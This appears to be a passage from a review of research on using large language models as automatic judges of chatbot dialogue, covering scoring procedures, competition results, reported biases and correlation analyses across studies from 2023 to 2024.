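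For dialogue, Fu and colleagues instead put the conversation into a prompt with a question, such as whether the AI's responses were interesting, and measured how likely the answer "Yes" was. Their dialogue results therefore don't show how well the likelihood of the reply itself measures its quality.

The alternative is to ask for a number. Lin and Chen (2023), in *LLM-EVAL*, asked for several at once. Their prompt begins with a schema, a machine-readable list of the qualities to score and the range of each score. An instruction to score the reply from 0 to 5 (or 0 to 100) comes next, followed by the dialogue history and the reply. In their example, a single request returns 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that asking ChatGPT to explain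 its ratings consistently brought them closer to human ratings.

Written numbers have two weaknesses, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, set out to fix. One digit often dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Models also tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many replies tie. G-Eval works as follows:

1. The researcher describes the task and the criteria. For how engaging a reply is, the scale runs from 1 (dull) to 3 (interesting).
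2. The model writes its own list of evaluation steps from that description.
3. A new prompt combines the description, the steps, the dialogue and the reply, and ends with a form that has a blank for the score.
4. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by how probable the model finds each one.

The last step is

score = Σ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ

where the sᵢ are the scores on the scale. GPT-4 did not return probabilities at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues had it fill in the form 20 times with some randomness and used the frequencies instead. Fourteen 3s and six 2s give 2.7. Such fractions help when the standard is an average of several human ratings, which itself takes many values. When the standard is a single whole number from GPT-4, the lack of ties counts against them under Spearman's ρ.

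The fourth procedure asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the response relevant to the context?", and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Huynh, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, used this formula to judge whether a reply was good. (The paper describes both terms as log probabilities. That must be a slip, since with logarithms better replies would get lower scores.)

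| Procedure | What the model has to write | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the reply (GPTScore) | Nothing | Needed for every token of the reply |
| Written number (LLM-Eval) | Scores in the right format | Not needed |
| Weighted average (G-Eval) | Evaluation steps, then a score | Needed for the score, unless the researcher samples many times |
| Yes-or-no ratio | Nothing | Needed for two tokens |

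Anyone who runs an open model can see all its token probabilities, but the company behind a closed model decides which ones users see. In early 2023, OpenAI's interface returned them for GPT-3 but not for ChatGPT or GPT-4. That has since changed, and *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes an interface that lists the five most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities, which is enough to calculate a weighted average score. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.2 each to scores of 3 and 2, the weighted average is 3.4.

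The yes-or-no ratio suits models that follow instructions poorly, because it doesn't depend on what they would write. Suppose a weak model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.92 over words that would continue the chat. Its written answer would almost certainly be useless, but the ratio is still a usable 0.75. A general bias towards "Yes" also does little harm, as long as better replies still get higher ratios.

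Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, gave another reason to avoid numbers. They suspected that models were insensitive to numerical values, so a prompt without clear criteria for each score would produce erratic scores. They calculated the yes-or-no score as max(P(yes), 1 − P(no)). Later that year, Zhang and colleagues also used yes-or-no probabilities to compare 28 open models.

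### The first tests on dialogue

In January 2023, before GPT-4 came out, Huynh and colleagues asked how much a judge's type, its size and the examples in its prompt matter. They used eight sets of human ratings from the DSTC10 collection, including FED and the two parts of USR. Each prompt contained four example replies with their ratings. A search formula called BM25 picked the examples whose dialogue histories shared the most distinctive words with the one under evaluation. Averaging each model's eight Spearman correlations with people gives:

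| Model | Parameters | Instruction-tuned | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 7 billion | No | 0.11 |
| TNLGv2 | 6.7 billion | No | 0.21 |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | No | 0.29 |
| TNLGv2 | 530 billion | No | 0.34 |
| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | Yes | 0.51 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | Yes | 0.56 |

Flan-T5 fits on a single graphics card, yet it beat a model more than 170 times its size on seven of the eight sets. Without examples, it still averaged 0.47. The older measures averaged 0.44, even when the best one was chosen separately for each set.

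This is strong early evidence that a small judge can work, but it doesn't isolate instruction tuning as the cause. Flan-T5 was tuned on 1,836 tasks, some of them built from dialogue data, while TNLGv2 was trained on text that left out sources containing natural dialogue. Dialogue data alone can't explain the result, though, because InstructDial, a model of the same size and family tuned on 48 dialogue tasks, averaged only 0.41 without examples. The variety of Flan-T5's tasks seems to have helped.

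The choice of examples mattered nearly as much as size. On single replies from FED, the 6.7-billion-parameter TNLGv2 reached a correlation of 0.26 with random examples and 0.47 with examples similar in both history and reply. The 530-billion-parameter version rose from 0.38 to 0.51. More examples helped on some datasets and hurt on others. When the large model was given 12 random examples instead of 4, its correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.41 on single FED replies but fell from 0.25 to 0.16 on a set of empathetic conversations. The examples included human ratings, so a developer who wants this benefit has to collect ratings first.

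GPTScore found that, on FED, OpenAI's text-davinci-001 agreed with people more closely than the newer text-davinci-003, which had further tuning on human feedback. Fu and colleagues list both models at 175 billion parameters. Averaged over the separate qualities, the older model's correlation with people was 0.38 for single replies and 0.54 for whole conversations, while the newer model's was 0.33 and 0.14. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Text-curie-001, which has 6.7 billion parameters, got 0.25 and 0.29.

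The wording of the question had a large effect too. When Fu and colleagues asked text-curie-001 whether a reply was interesting, its scores had a correlation of 0.37 with people's ratings of interest. The correlation with the same ratings rose to 0.51 when they asked whether the reply was interesting, specific, engaging, relevant and correct.

Liu, Iter and colleagues tested G-Eval on the Topical-Chat replies from USR, and averaged the correlations for four qualities:

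| Judge | Average r | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

UniEval is an earlier T5 model that answers questions about text quality, similar to the yes-or-no judges. On Topical-Chat, G-Eval's Spearman correlation was 0.17 higher than UniEval's, but its Pearson correlation was only 0.02 higher. G-Eval did no better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. The paper concludes that Topical-Chat is a relatively easy test for G-Eval. This is plausible because the replies come from one small model and from people.

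It is hard to tell from this how much the full procedure contributed, because the researchers removed parts of it only in tests on news summaries. In those tests, GPT-4 reached 0.51 with the full procedure and 0.48 when simply asked for a score from 1 to 5. Replacing the weighted average with a single written score lowered GPT-4's result by about 0.01 and GPT-3.5's by about 0.06, so the extra steps seem to matter more for a weaker model.

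LLM-Eval's best-known result is a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with people's overall ratings of FED conversations. The judge was Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, not GPT-4. FED has only 124 conversations, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. The same method reached 0.51 on single FED replies and only 0.17 on conversations from another competition, DSTC9, so 0.71 is not a measure of prompted judges' general accuracy.

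Lin and Chen also beat the best DSTC10 competitor on the hidden datasets, averaging 0.38 against 0.31. Adding a human reference reply to the prompt didn't help, and the average fell to 0.37. On the new part of DSTC10, Claude averaged 0.38, ChatGPT 0.35 and text-davinci-003 0.30. Sampling Claude's answers with some randomness, instead of always taking the most likely token, lowered its average to 0.33. Scores from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 100 worked about equally well.

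### A competition won in a day

The next Dialogue System Technology Challenge, DSTC11, compared prompting with the older approach. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its two tasks. One was to build a judge that works in English, Chinese and Spanish, and the other was to build a judge whose scores remain reliable when someone rewords the replies.

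In *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) combined GPT-3.5 with several versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of the model used in USR. The XLM-RoBERTa models estimated whether a reply was well formed, whether it followed from the history, how predictable its words were and how engaging it was. The one-line prompt for GPT-3.5 asked it to rate a named quality from 1 to 5 and ended "Provide a single score and nothing else." The final score was a weighted sum of these scores, with larger weights for those that had correlated best with people's ratings on practice data.

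| System, multilingual task | Single replies (ρ) | English conversations (ρ) | Chinese conversations (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and XLM-RoBERTa | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 alone, one score per quality | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| XLM-RoBERTa alone | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The combined system won the multilingual task at both levels. Its official average of 0.69 for conversations includes 0.81 for Spanish, but the Spanish test set had only three conversations. Spearman's ρ for three untied scores can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and the baseline also scored 0.81 on Spanish. Without Spanish, the combined system averaged 0.62 and the baseline 0.35. In the task with reworded replies, the combined system also came first at judging individual replies, with 0.49, but on whole conversations it scored 0.30, below the baseline's 0.48.

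The researchers had spent months on the XLM-RoBERTa models and about a day on the prompts. GPT-3.5 alone still beat every other team on single replies in both tasks, and they called this a turning point for dialogue evaluation. When asked to score a whole conversation, GPT-3.5 sometimes scored each reply instead, and the team averaged those scores. Less often, it ignored the task and continued the chat, which smaller models do more. The team then repeated the request until it gave a number.

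Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues also looked at the cases where GPT-3.5 and people differed by more than three points. GPT-3.5 always gave the lower score. In one case, a chatbot claimed that "weed" had manufactured oversized tennis rackets. The reply was clumsy but broadly correct, since Weed was a company that made oversized aluminium rackets in the 1970s. People gave it 4.7 out of 5 for appropriateness. GPT-3.5 gave it a 1, which was far too low, on the grounds that the word might confuse or offend. The researchers blame training that steers the model away from sensitive subjects.

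However, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues report that agreement between the human raters for English was close to random until the team brought in a pool of workers it already knew. Some of the English replies also came from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5, so the judge was partly scoring the output of related models.

### GPT-4 takes the place of human raters

GPT-4's reputation as the standard judge of chat replies came mostly from a different task, comparing answers from AI assistants. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 and people prefer the same answers. The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and collected about 3,000 votes from experts on which of two answers was better. They also gathered about 30,000 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users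 ask two anonymous chatbots a question and pick the better answer.

GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This figure isn't on the same scale as the correlations above, because choosing at random between two answers gives 50% agreement but a correlation of zero. If the votes split evenly and there are no ties, 80% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, close to G-Eval's result on Topical-Chat.

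Still, the finding that GPT-4 was as good as another person was persuasive, and GPT-4 was much cheaper and could explain its verdicts. The first version of *G-Eval* had appeared on March 29, 2023, in the same month as GPT-4, and later papers often cite it alongside the work of Zheng and colleagues. By October, *CycleAlign* (2023) was attributing GPT-4's wide use to its consistency with human judgment. Its human raters agreed with GPT-4 that the paper's new training method produced less harmful replies, on data where an automatic reward model had preferred the older method. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as "a proxy for human evaluation". *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) used GPT-4 to score AI therapists for empathy, citing Zheng and colleagues, but also hired two psychotherapists.

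Rating a therapist's empathy is very different from choosing between two answers to a coding question, so the 80% figure is only weak evidence that GPT-4 can give a single chat reply the right score from 1 to 5. In 2024, researchers found that GPT-4 agreed less with people on newer chatbot dialogues.

### Early objections and the replies to them

The people who promoted GPT-4 as a judge also documented many of its faults. Zheng and colleagues found that the order of two answers could change the verdict. They used GPT-3.5 to generate two similar answers to each question, then asked each judge to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude 1 in 24%.

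The researchers replied that the test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. Their remedy was to ask GPT-4 twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and to count a win only if the same answer won both times. Showing GPT-4 three worked examples raised its consistency to 77.5%, but made each request four times as expensive, and the researchers were unsure whether the examples would introduce new biases. A judge that scores one reply at a time can't be biased by the order of the replies, though the order of qualities or examples in its prompt could still affect its scores.

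Another worry was that model judges would favor longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only two. This is good evidence that GPT-4 detects plain repetition, but it could still favor long answers in which each addition contributes a little, as is usual in long chatbot replies.

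Wrong answers could also mislead GPT-4 on problems it could solve. In 20 trials with mathematics questions, it accepted an incorrect answer 14 times. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to six. Giving it a reference solution cut this to three, but open-ended chat questions have no such solution.

Both Zheng and colleagues and *G-Eval* suggested that judges may favour text from related models, but neither had enough data to settle the question. Researchers were still trying to build less biased and more consistent judges in 2026, when *FairJudge* appeared.

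The objection that researchers answered least well was that GPT-4 was closed and kept changing. Liu, Iter and colleagues listed this among G-Eval's limitations, noting that access cost money and that updates could make results inconsistent, but they offered no remedy. Other researchers began naming the dated version they used, such as gpt-4-0613 in the therapy study. This identifies the model that produced the scores, but others can't repeat the work once OpenAI has retired that version.

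## Late 2023: 28 open models are tested as dialogue judges

By the end of 2023, anyone could download dozens of instruction-tuned models, but researchers had tried only a few of them as judges of dialogue. That December, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues released *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, which compared 28 open models and two proprietary ones. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2024.

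The models judged material from 12 datasets, six of single replies and six of whole dialogues, and scored five qualities at each level. For single replies, one of these was specificity, which is whether a reply responds to the particular conversation or would fit almost any. The open models answered a yes-or-no question about each quality, and the relative probability of "Yes" became the score. The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between a model's scores and the standard scores for each dataset. The study's best-known figures are averages over datasets and qualities, so one figure for single replies can average up to 30 correlations.

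Three members of the team had run a smaller study two months earlier, in October. *xDial-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight open models with 7 billion parameters, along with ChatGPT, on 14,930 replies and 8,691 dialogues. It covered only the relevance of replies and the coherence of dialogues. All its standard scores came from people, which makes it a useful check on the December study, where many came from GPT-4.

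### GPT-4 fills in the missing ratings

Only the FED dataset had human scores for every quality. Zhang and colleagues filled in the missing scores for the other datasets with the average of five rounds of GPT-4's scores.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much the averaging helps. It gives the reliability of an average of k rounds from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

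With k = 5 and r = 0.65, roughly the correlation between two rounds, the formula gives 3.25/3.60, or about 0.90. Two rounds would have given 0.79 and ten 0.95, so five was a sensible number.

Averaging only removes errors that change from round to round, though. If GPT-4 takes a certain kind of joke literally and marks it down, it will probably do so in all five rounds, and the average will still be wrong. A reliability of 0.90 means that GPT-4 would give nearly the same scores again, but people might score the replies differently.

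The gaps were largest for whole dialogues, where five of the six datasets have only GPT-4's labels. Suppose a small model correlates with GPT-4 at 0.55 on each of those five and with people at 0.40 on the sixth. Its average is 0.525. If its correlation with people were only 0.10, the average would still be 0.475. A developer who reads these averages as agreement with people would hardly notice the drop.

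On specificity, the scores of Tulu-13B, one of the best open models in the study, had a correlation of 0.427 with the reference scores in the full data, but 0.193 when the researchers used only human ratings. The drop could mean that more than half of the model's apparent skill came from scoring replies as GPT-4 does, but it does not prove this.

The two figures come from different datasets as well as different raters, so the gap between them may not be due to the raters alone. The human-only figure leaves out every dataset whose raters hadn't scored specificity. This gives more weight to FED, where earlier measures had also performed poorly. Separating the two causes would require comparing the model with GPT-4 and with people on the same replies.

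Some drop is expected because GPT-4 itself agrees only partly with people. Their correlation averaged 0.564 for single replies, across the qualities both had scored. If a small model resembled people only through what it shares with GPT-4, its correlation with people would be the product of the other two correlations, 0.427 × 0.564, or 0.24, which is not far above the observed 0.193. This calculation is rough because 0.564 is an average over several qualities, and GPT-4 may do worse on specificity.

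### What changes when people are the standard

The October study included some of the same models, so their results with human scores can stand beside the December averages:

| Model | Replies, December (mixed labels) | Replies, October (people only) | Dialogues, December (mostly GPT-4) | Dialogues, October (people only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.161 | 0.190 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.326 | 0.337 | 0.525 | 0.441 |
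| Difference | 0.251 | 0.299 | 0.364 | 0.251 |

The October figures are for English. Alpaca does far better than LLaMA in every column, so the benefit of instruction tuning isn't an artefact of GPT-4's labels.

For whole dialogues, however, the benefit looks about 45% larger in the study where GPT-4 supplied most of the labels. The two studies covered different qualities, which may fully explain the gap. Alpaca was also trained on examples from text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, and may have picked up preferences that GPT-4 shares. Finally, GPT-4's averaged scores may be less noisy than those of a few crowdworkers, which would raise any judge's correlation with GPT-4's scores.

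Alpaca did surprisingly well against ChatGPT when both were compared with human ratings. On the coherence of English dialogues, Alpaca's agreement with people was 0.441 and ChatGPT's was 0.419. *xDial-Eval* describes ChatGPT as better than the other models in all languages, but its results show Alpaca slightly ahead on dialogue coherence in English and German. On single replies, ChatGPT was well ahead, at 0.471 to Alpaca's 0.337. Some of the difference may come from the scoring method, because ChatGPT wrote a number from 1 to 5 while Alpaca's scores came from probabilities.

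### GPT-4 against people

GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings was 0.564 for single replies and 0.669 for whole dialogues. These results are the main support for using GPT-4 in place of human raters. They are decent for this field, where the best older measures had reached about 0.3 on unfamiliar replies two years earlier.

But the 0.669 comes from FED's 125 dialogues, so its 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.76. More importantly, the correlation is lower on the six datasets of single replies, which contain far more material. Randomness in GPT-4 explains little of the shortfall. If the 0.564 uses the five-round averages, correcting it for GPT-4's noise means dividing by √0.90, which only raises it to 0.59. The human ratings are noisy too. Assuming their reliability is 0.80, correcting for both sources of noise gives about 0.66, which would still leave a good deal of disagreement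 that noise doesn't explain.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' rankings under GPT-4's labels and under human labels. For someone choosing a judge, the ranking matters more than the size of the correlations, because the same model would still be the best choice if every model's correlation fell by half when human labels replaced GPT-4's.

The October results allow a small version of the same comparison. For single replies, four models finished in the same order both times:

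| Model | December (mixed labels) | October (people only) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 0.326 | 0.337 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.200 | 0.065 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.075 | 0.038 |

Two random orderings of four models would match one time in 24, so the matching order is weak evidence on its own, and Vicuna led LLaMA-2 by only 0.001 in December. But Alpaca had a large lead under both standards. Nothing here suggests that GPT-4's labels would lead a developer to pick the wrong model from these four.

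### Model size

Three families of models appeared in the December study in two sizes. Their averages for single replies were:

| Family | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.075 | 0.353 | +0.278 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.200 | 0.216 | +0.016 |
| Vicuna | 0.201 | 0.296 | +0.095 |

The larger model did better each time, but the gains were too uneven for an average of the three to mean much. Vicuna's average for whole dialogues fell as model size increased.

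LLaMA's jump from 7 to 13 billion parameters is odd. Without any instruction tuning, LLaMA-13B beat both Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations. Vicuna-13B's average was 0.057 lower than LLaMA-13B's, although the same kind of training had raised the average by 0.126 at 7 billion parameters.

The results for untuned models are probably erratic. Nobody has trained such a model to answer the question at the end of a prompt. Its score is a ratio of two probabilities that may both be tiny, and small changes in wording can shift them. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 0.200 in one study and 0.065 in the other, which also suggests erratic results, although the data differed. Another possibility is that LLaMA-13B could already answer a yes-or-no question, so tuning had less to add. But then LLaMA-2-13B, a newer model that Meta trained on more text, should have been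 able to do so too, and it reached only 0.216.

Among the tuned models, the table compares sizes only for Vicuna, and the results are mixed. They don't establish that the 13-billion-parameter version judges better than the 7-billion-parameter one, though it is reasonable to expect some benefit from the larger size.

Among models in this size range, size mattered less than other factors. Models of nearly the same size covered almost the full spread of results, from 0.020 for Dolly-12B to 0.444 for Tulu-13B. Alpaca-7B beat Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-2-13B and Dolly-12B with little more than half their parameters.

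*xDial-Eval* also provides direct evidence that 7 billion parameters are enough to judge relevance. It further trained several models on 200,000 automatically built examples of judging whether a reply was relevant or a dialogue coherent. This raised LLaMA-2-7B's correlation with people's relevance ratings in English from 0.065 to 0.565, above ChatGPT's 0.471. The training added almost no parameters, so the model's low initial correlation wasn't due to its size. Mendonça and colleagues returned to the effects of size and training data in 2024, with newer models and the much larger SODA-Eval.

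### Training data

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference between tuned models to the variety of their instruction data. On this account, a model trained on many kinds of task is better prepared for an unfamiliar one, such as judging whether a reply is specific. The idea is plausible and fits the earlier success of Flan-T5, but some pairs of models in the study support it better than others.

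The four tuned models started from two kinds of base model and learned from very different examples:

| Model | Base model | Instruction data | Average for single replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-13B | LLaMA-13B | A mixture of open instruction datasets | 0.444 |
| Alpaca-7B | LLaMA-7B | 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003 | 0.326 |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaMA-13B | About 70,000 conversations that users had shared | 0.296 |
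| Dolly-12B | Pythia-12B | About 15,000 examples written by employees of the company Databricks | 0.020 |

The best-controlled comparison is between Alpaca-7B and LLaMA-7B, which share a base and a size. Because LLaMA-7B had no instruction data, the comparison shows that instruction tuning helps but can't show whether variety in the instruction data helps.

Comparing Tulu-13B with Vicuna-13B is more informative. Both models started from LLaMA-13B, and Tulu's average was one and a half times Vicuna's. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Smith, Beltagy and Hajishirzi, 2023) introduced Tulu as the best of many models trained on 12 open instruction datasets, some written by people and some by other models. Tulu's training mixture contains the kind of conversations Vicuna was trained on, plus a great deal of other data, including Dolly's examples and the Flan tasks.

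This result fits the variety explanation, but it would also be expected if the amount of data mattered, or if one part of the training data caused most of the effect. The Flan tasks are an obvious candidate, because many of them require a short answer to a question about a text, which is almost exactly what a yes-or-no judge has to do, whereas Vicuna's conversations mostly taught it to write long, helpful answers.

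The results for the two smaller models support the second reading. Alpaca-7B beat Vicuna-7B by 0.326 to 0.201, though it was trained from the same base on fewer examples. Alpaca was also ahead when the models were compared with people's ratings, by 0.337 to 0.211 on relevance and 0.441 to 0.347 on coherence. Its examples, which a single model wrote, are unlikely to be more varied than Vicuna's 70,000 conversations on whatever subjects users brought up. But they are closer in form to the judging task, because each one pairs an instruction with an answer, often a short one.

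Dolly has the most striking score but is the least useful case for settling the matter. Its average of 0.020 means that its scores had practically no relation to the standard. This could be because its examples cover several kinds of task, because it had a different base model, or because it had the fewest examples of the four. Tulu's mixture includes Dolly's examples, so they evidently do no great harm when combined with others.

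Smith and colleagues give another reason to doubt that variety in training data is good in itself. They tested their models on factual knowledge, reasoning, coding and several other abilities, and found that different datasets helped with different skills and no single dataset or combination was best at everything. If that holds for judging too, a developer should look for training data that resembles the judging task, and a broad mixture would just be a good way to make sure some of the data does.

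A proper test would change only the number of task types and keep the base model and the number of examples fixed, but none of these pairs does that. The evidence shows that the choice of instruction data makes a large difference, but not which property of the data is responsible.

The text a model is trained on before instruction tuning also matters. Among the untuned models in *xDial-Eval*, Falcon-7B and Baichuan-2-7B had correlations of 0.143 and 0.175 on English replies, compared with 0.038 for LLaMA-7B. *xDial-Eval* suggests that the first two models' original training data was more like the test dialogues, and notes that Falcon's included conversations from social media.

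The same study also tested the models on dialogues machine-translated into nine other languages, and these results show the effect of the original training data more clearly. On single replies, Alpaca's correlation with human judgments fell from 0.337 in English to 0.131 in Hindi. Phoenix-7B did better in Hindi, at 0.214. It is a version of the multilingual model BLOOM, tuned on instructions translated into more than 40 languages. Yet it scored only 0.112 in Korean and 0.174 in Russian, below Alpaca in both. BLOOM's original training text covered 46 languages, but not Korean or Russian. Instruction tuning in a language apparently can't make up for a base model trained on very little text in that language.

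### Averaging several judges

No open model was best at everything, so Zhang and colleagues tried averaging the scores of several. The averaged scores agreed with the standard better than the individual models' scores did.

The arithmetic behind this is the same as for repeated rounds of GPT-4. Suppose k judges each correlate with the standard at v and with each other at w, and their scores have the same spread. Their average correlates with the standard at

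v / √((1 + (k − 1)·w) / k)

If three judges each reach 0.44 and correlate with each other at 0.5, their average reaches 0.54. If they correlate at 0.9, it reaches only 0.46, because they make mostly the same mistakes. Averaging therefore works best with judges that are about equally good and as different from each other as possible. Three versions of LLaMA with similar tuning may be too alike.

*xDial-Eval* put this to use by combining language models with an older kind of judge. The researchers chose two networks of the same general type as USR, PoE for single replies and FineD-Eval for dialogues, which had learned to tell real conversations from scrambled or mismatched ones. PoE had about 550 million parameters in this version, and on English replies it agreed with people better than any of the open language models did before extra training. The researchers averaged the scores of each network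 with those of a language model that had been through the extra training on 200,000 examples:

| English data | Language model alone | Older network alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, replies | 0.363 | 0.464 | 0.476 |
| Alpaca-7B, replies | 0.548 | 0.464 | 0.543 |
| Falcon-7B, dialogues | 0.376 | 0.386 | 0.445 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, dialogues | 0.444 | 0.386 | 0.477 |

Averaging scores helped most with Falcon and FineD-Eval, which were about equally good. It did not help Alpaca, which was already well ahead of PoE on replies. Averaging helped more in the other languages. Across all ten languages, the best pair had an average correlation with human scores of 0.489 for replies and 0.422 for dialogues, compared with 0.424 and 0.376 for ChatGPT.

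The December study also tried combining one model's scores for separate qualities. This takes less compute because it requires only one model, but the same formula suggests that the benefit is limited, since averaging can't remove errors that all of the model's scores share.

Combining models also takes more memory and time. Three 13-billion-parameter models together need about 78 gigabytes of memory, and scoring takes roughly three times as long as with one. This reduces the advantage for someone who wanted a small judge because it fits on one graphics card.

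### Altered replies and missed faults

A correlation depends on which faults happen to occur in the test data. To examine particular faults, Zhang and colleagues deliberately altered replies and dialogues and checked whether the models' scores responded as they should. This kind of test needs no raters, because a sensible reply should score lower after a contradiction is inserted, even if nobody knows the right score for either version.

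Models with good correlations failed some of these tests. In particular, they missed contradictions and repetition.

Repetition is one way this can happen. *xDial-Eval* illustrates its prompt for coherence with a short dialogue in which a user mentions that their dog was sick on the carpet. The chatbot asks, "Did you clean it up?" The user says yes, and the chatbot asks the same question again. A human reader notices the mistake immediately, but the second question is grammatical, polite and about the carpet, so a judge that mostly checks whether a reply fits the topic will accept it. It may even score the repeated question above a better reply that moves the conversation on, because the repeated words match the history exactly.

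A small calculation shows how little such rare faults affect a correlation. Suppose 2% of replies contain a contradiction, and that a contradiction lowers the standard score by two points. Let the scores otherwise have a standard deviation of one point, and imagine a judge that is perfect in every respect except that it never notices contradictions. Its correlation with the standard is

1 / √(1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 2²) ≈ 0.96

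Missing every contradiction in the data lowers the judge's score by 0.04, to 0.96. Real judges score so far below 0.96 for other reasons that nobody would notice the drop.

The loss matters more with better chatbots, because contradictions and similar faults make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes. The results on the altered replies were therefore an early sign that correlations from the older datasets would overstate how well the models judge newer chatbots.

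The tests are also limited because their faults are artificial. A contradiction inserted into a finished reply may be cruder than one a chatbot produces, or may fit the text more awkwardly, so a model that passes could still miss subtler cases. Failing is more informative, because a judge that misses a deliberate contradiction is unlikely to do better with one that a fluent chatbot makes ten lines after the statement it contradicts.

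## 2024: GPT-4 is tested on newer chatbot dialogues

At the start of 2024, most of the evidence that GPT-4 could judge chat came from replies by much weaker chatbots. In July, Mendonça and colleagues argued in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* that such replies no longer test a judge properly. In their example from FED, one speaker is chatting with clients online, and the other asks what service they provide. Mitsuku replied, "Is there only one?" When the researchers gave two newer models the same question, Claude 3 Haiku called itself a sort of digital concierge, and Llama-3-70B said it offered technical support for software.

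GPT-4 gave all three replies a 5 for fluency. For relevance, it gave Mitsuku's reply a 2 and the two newer chatbots' replies a 5. Almost any judge can identify Mitsuku's reply as the worst. A developer in 2024 was more likely to be choosing between the two newer chatbots, whose replies got the same scores for both fluency and relevance.

The guidelines for human raters cause a subtler problem. In the older collections, raters score fluency and relevance, because older chatbots failed at relevance in particular. A reply can be fluent and relevant but contradict something the chatbot said earlier, and Mendonça and colleagues argue that raters who follow these guidelines score it too high. A judge that misses the contradiction also scores the reply too high, which raises its correlation with the raters.

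The same three researchers later compared the faults in 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection of 1.5 million dialogues by GPT-3.5, with the faults that Sarah Finch and colleagues had found in four chatbots from before 2022:

| Fault | Four older chatbots | SODA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 71% |
| Relevance | 48% | 0% |
| Common sense | 28% | 12% |
| Coherence (mostly contradictions) | 15% | 14% |
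| Repetition | 7% | 8% |
| Fluency | 1% | 0% |

Irrelevant replies disappeared, but contradictions stayed about as common as before. Even the four older chatbots had few problems with fluency. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-3.5 because it wrote both sides of every SODA dialogue and never had to respond to a confusing human.

### One hundred whole dialogues

For their July experiment, Mendonça and colleagues used the first 100 dialogues of SODA's test set. Three members of their laboratory, two of whom co-wrote the paper, marked each dialogue as good or bad for fluency, coherence and common sense, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. None of them found a fluency fault. By majority vote, they judged 12 dialogues incoherent.

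The researchers then gave the same dialogues to several models. In their own prompt, they repeated the annotators' guidelines and asked for four scores with no explanation. They also tried the G-Eval and LLM-Eval procedures from 2023.

| Judge | Prompt | Coherence | Common sense | Overall quality (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Their own | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | G-Eval | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
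| GPT-4 | LLM-Eval | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | Their own | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3-70B | Their own | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | Their own | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

With 100 dialogues, the 95% interval around 0.38 is roughly 0.20 to 0.54. The prompt used did not visibly affect GPT-4's overall scores.

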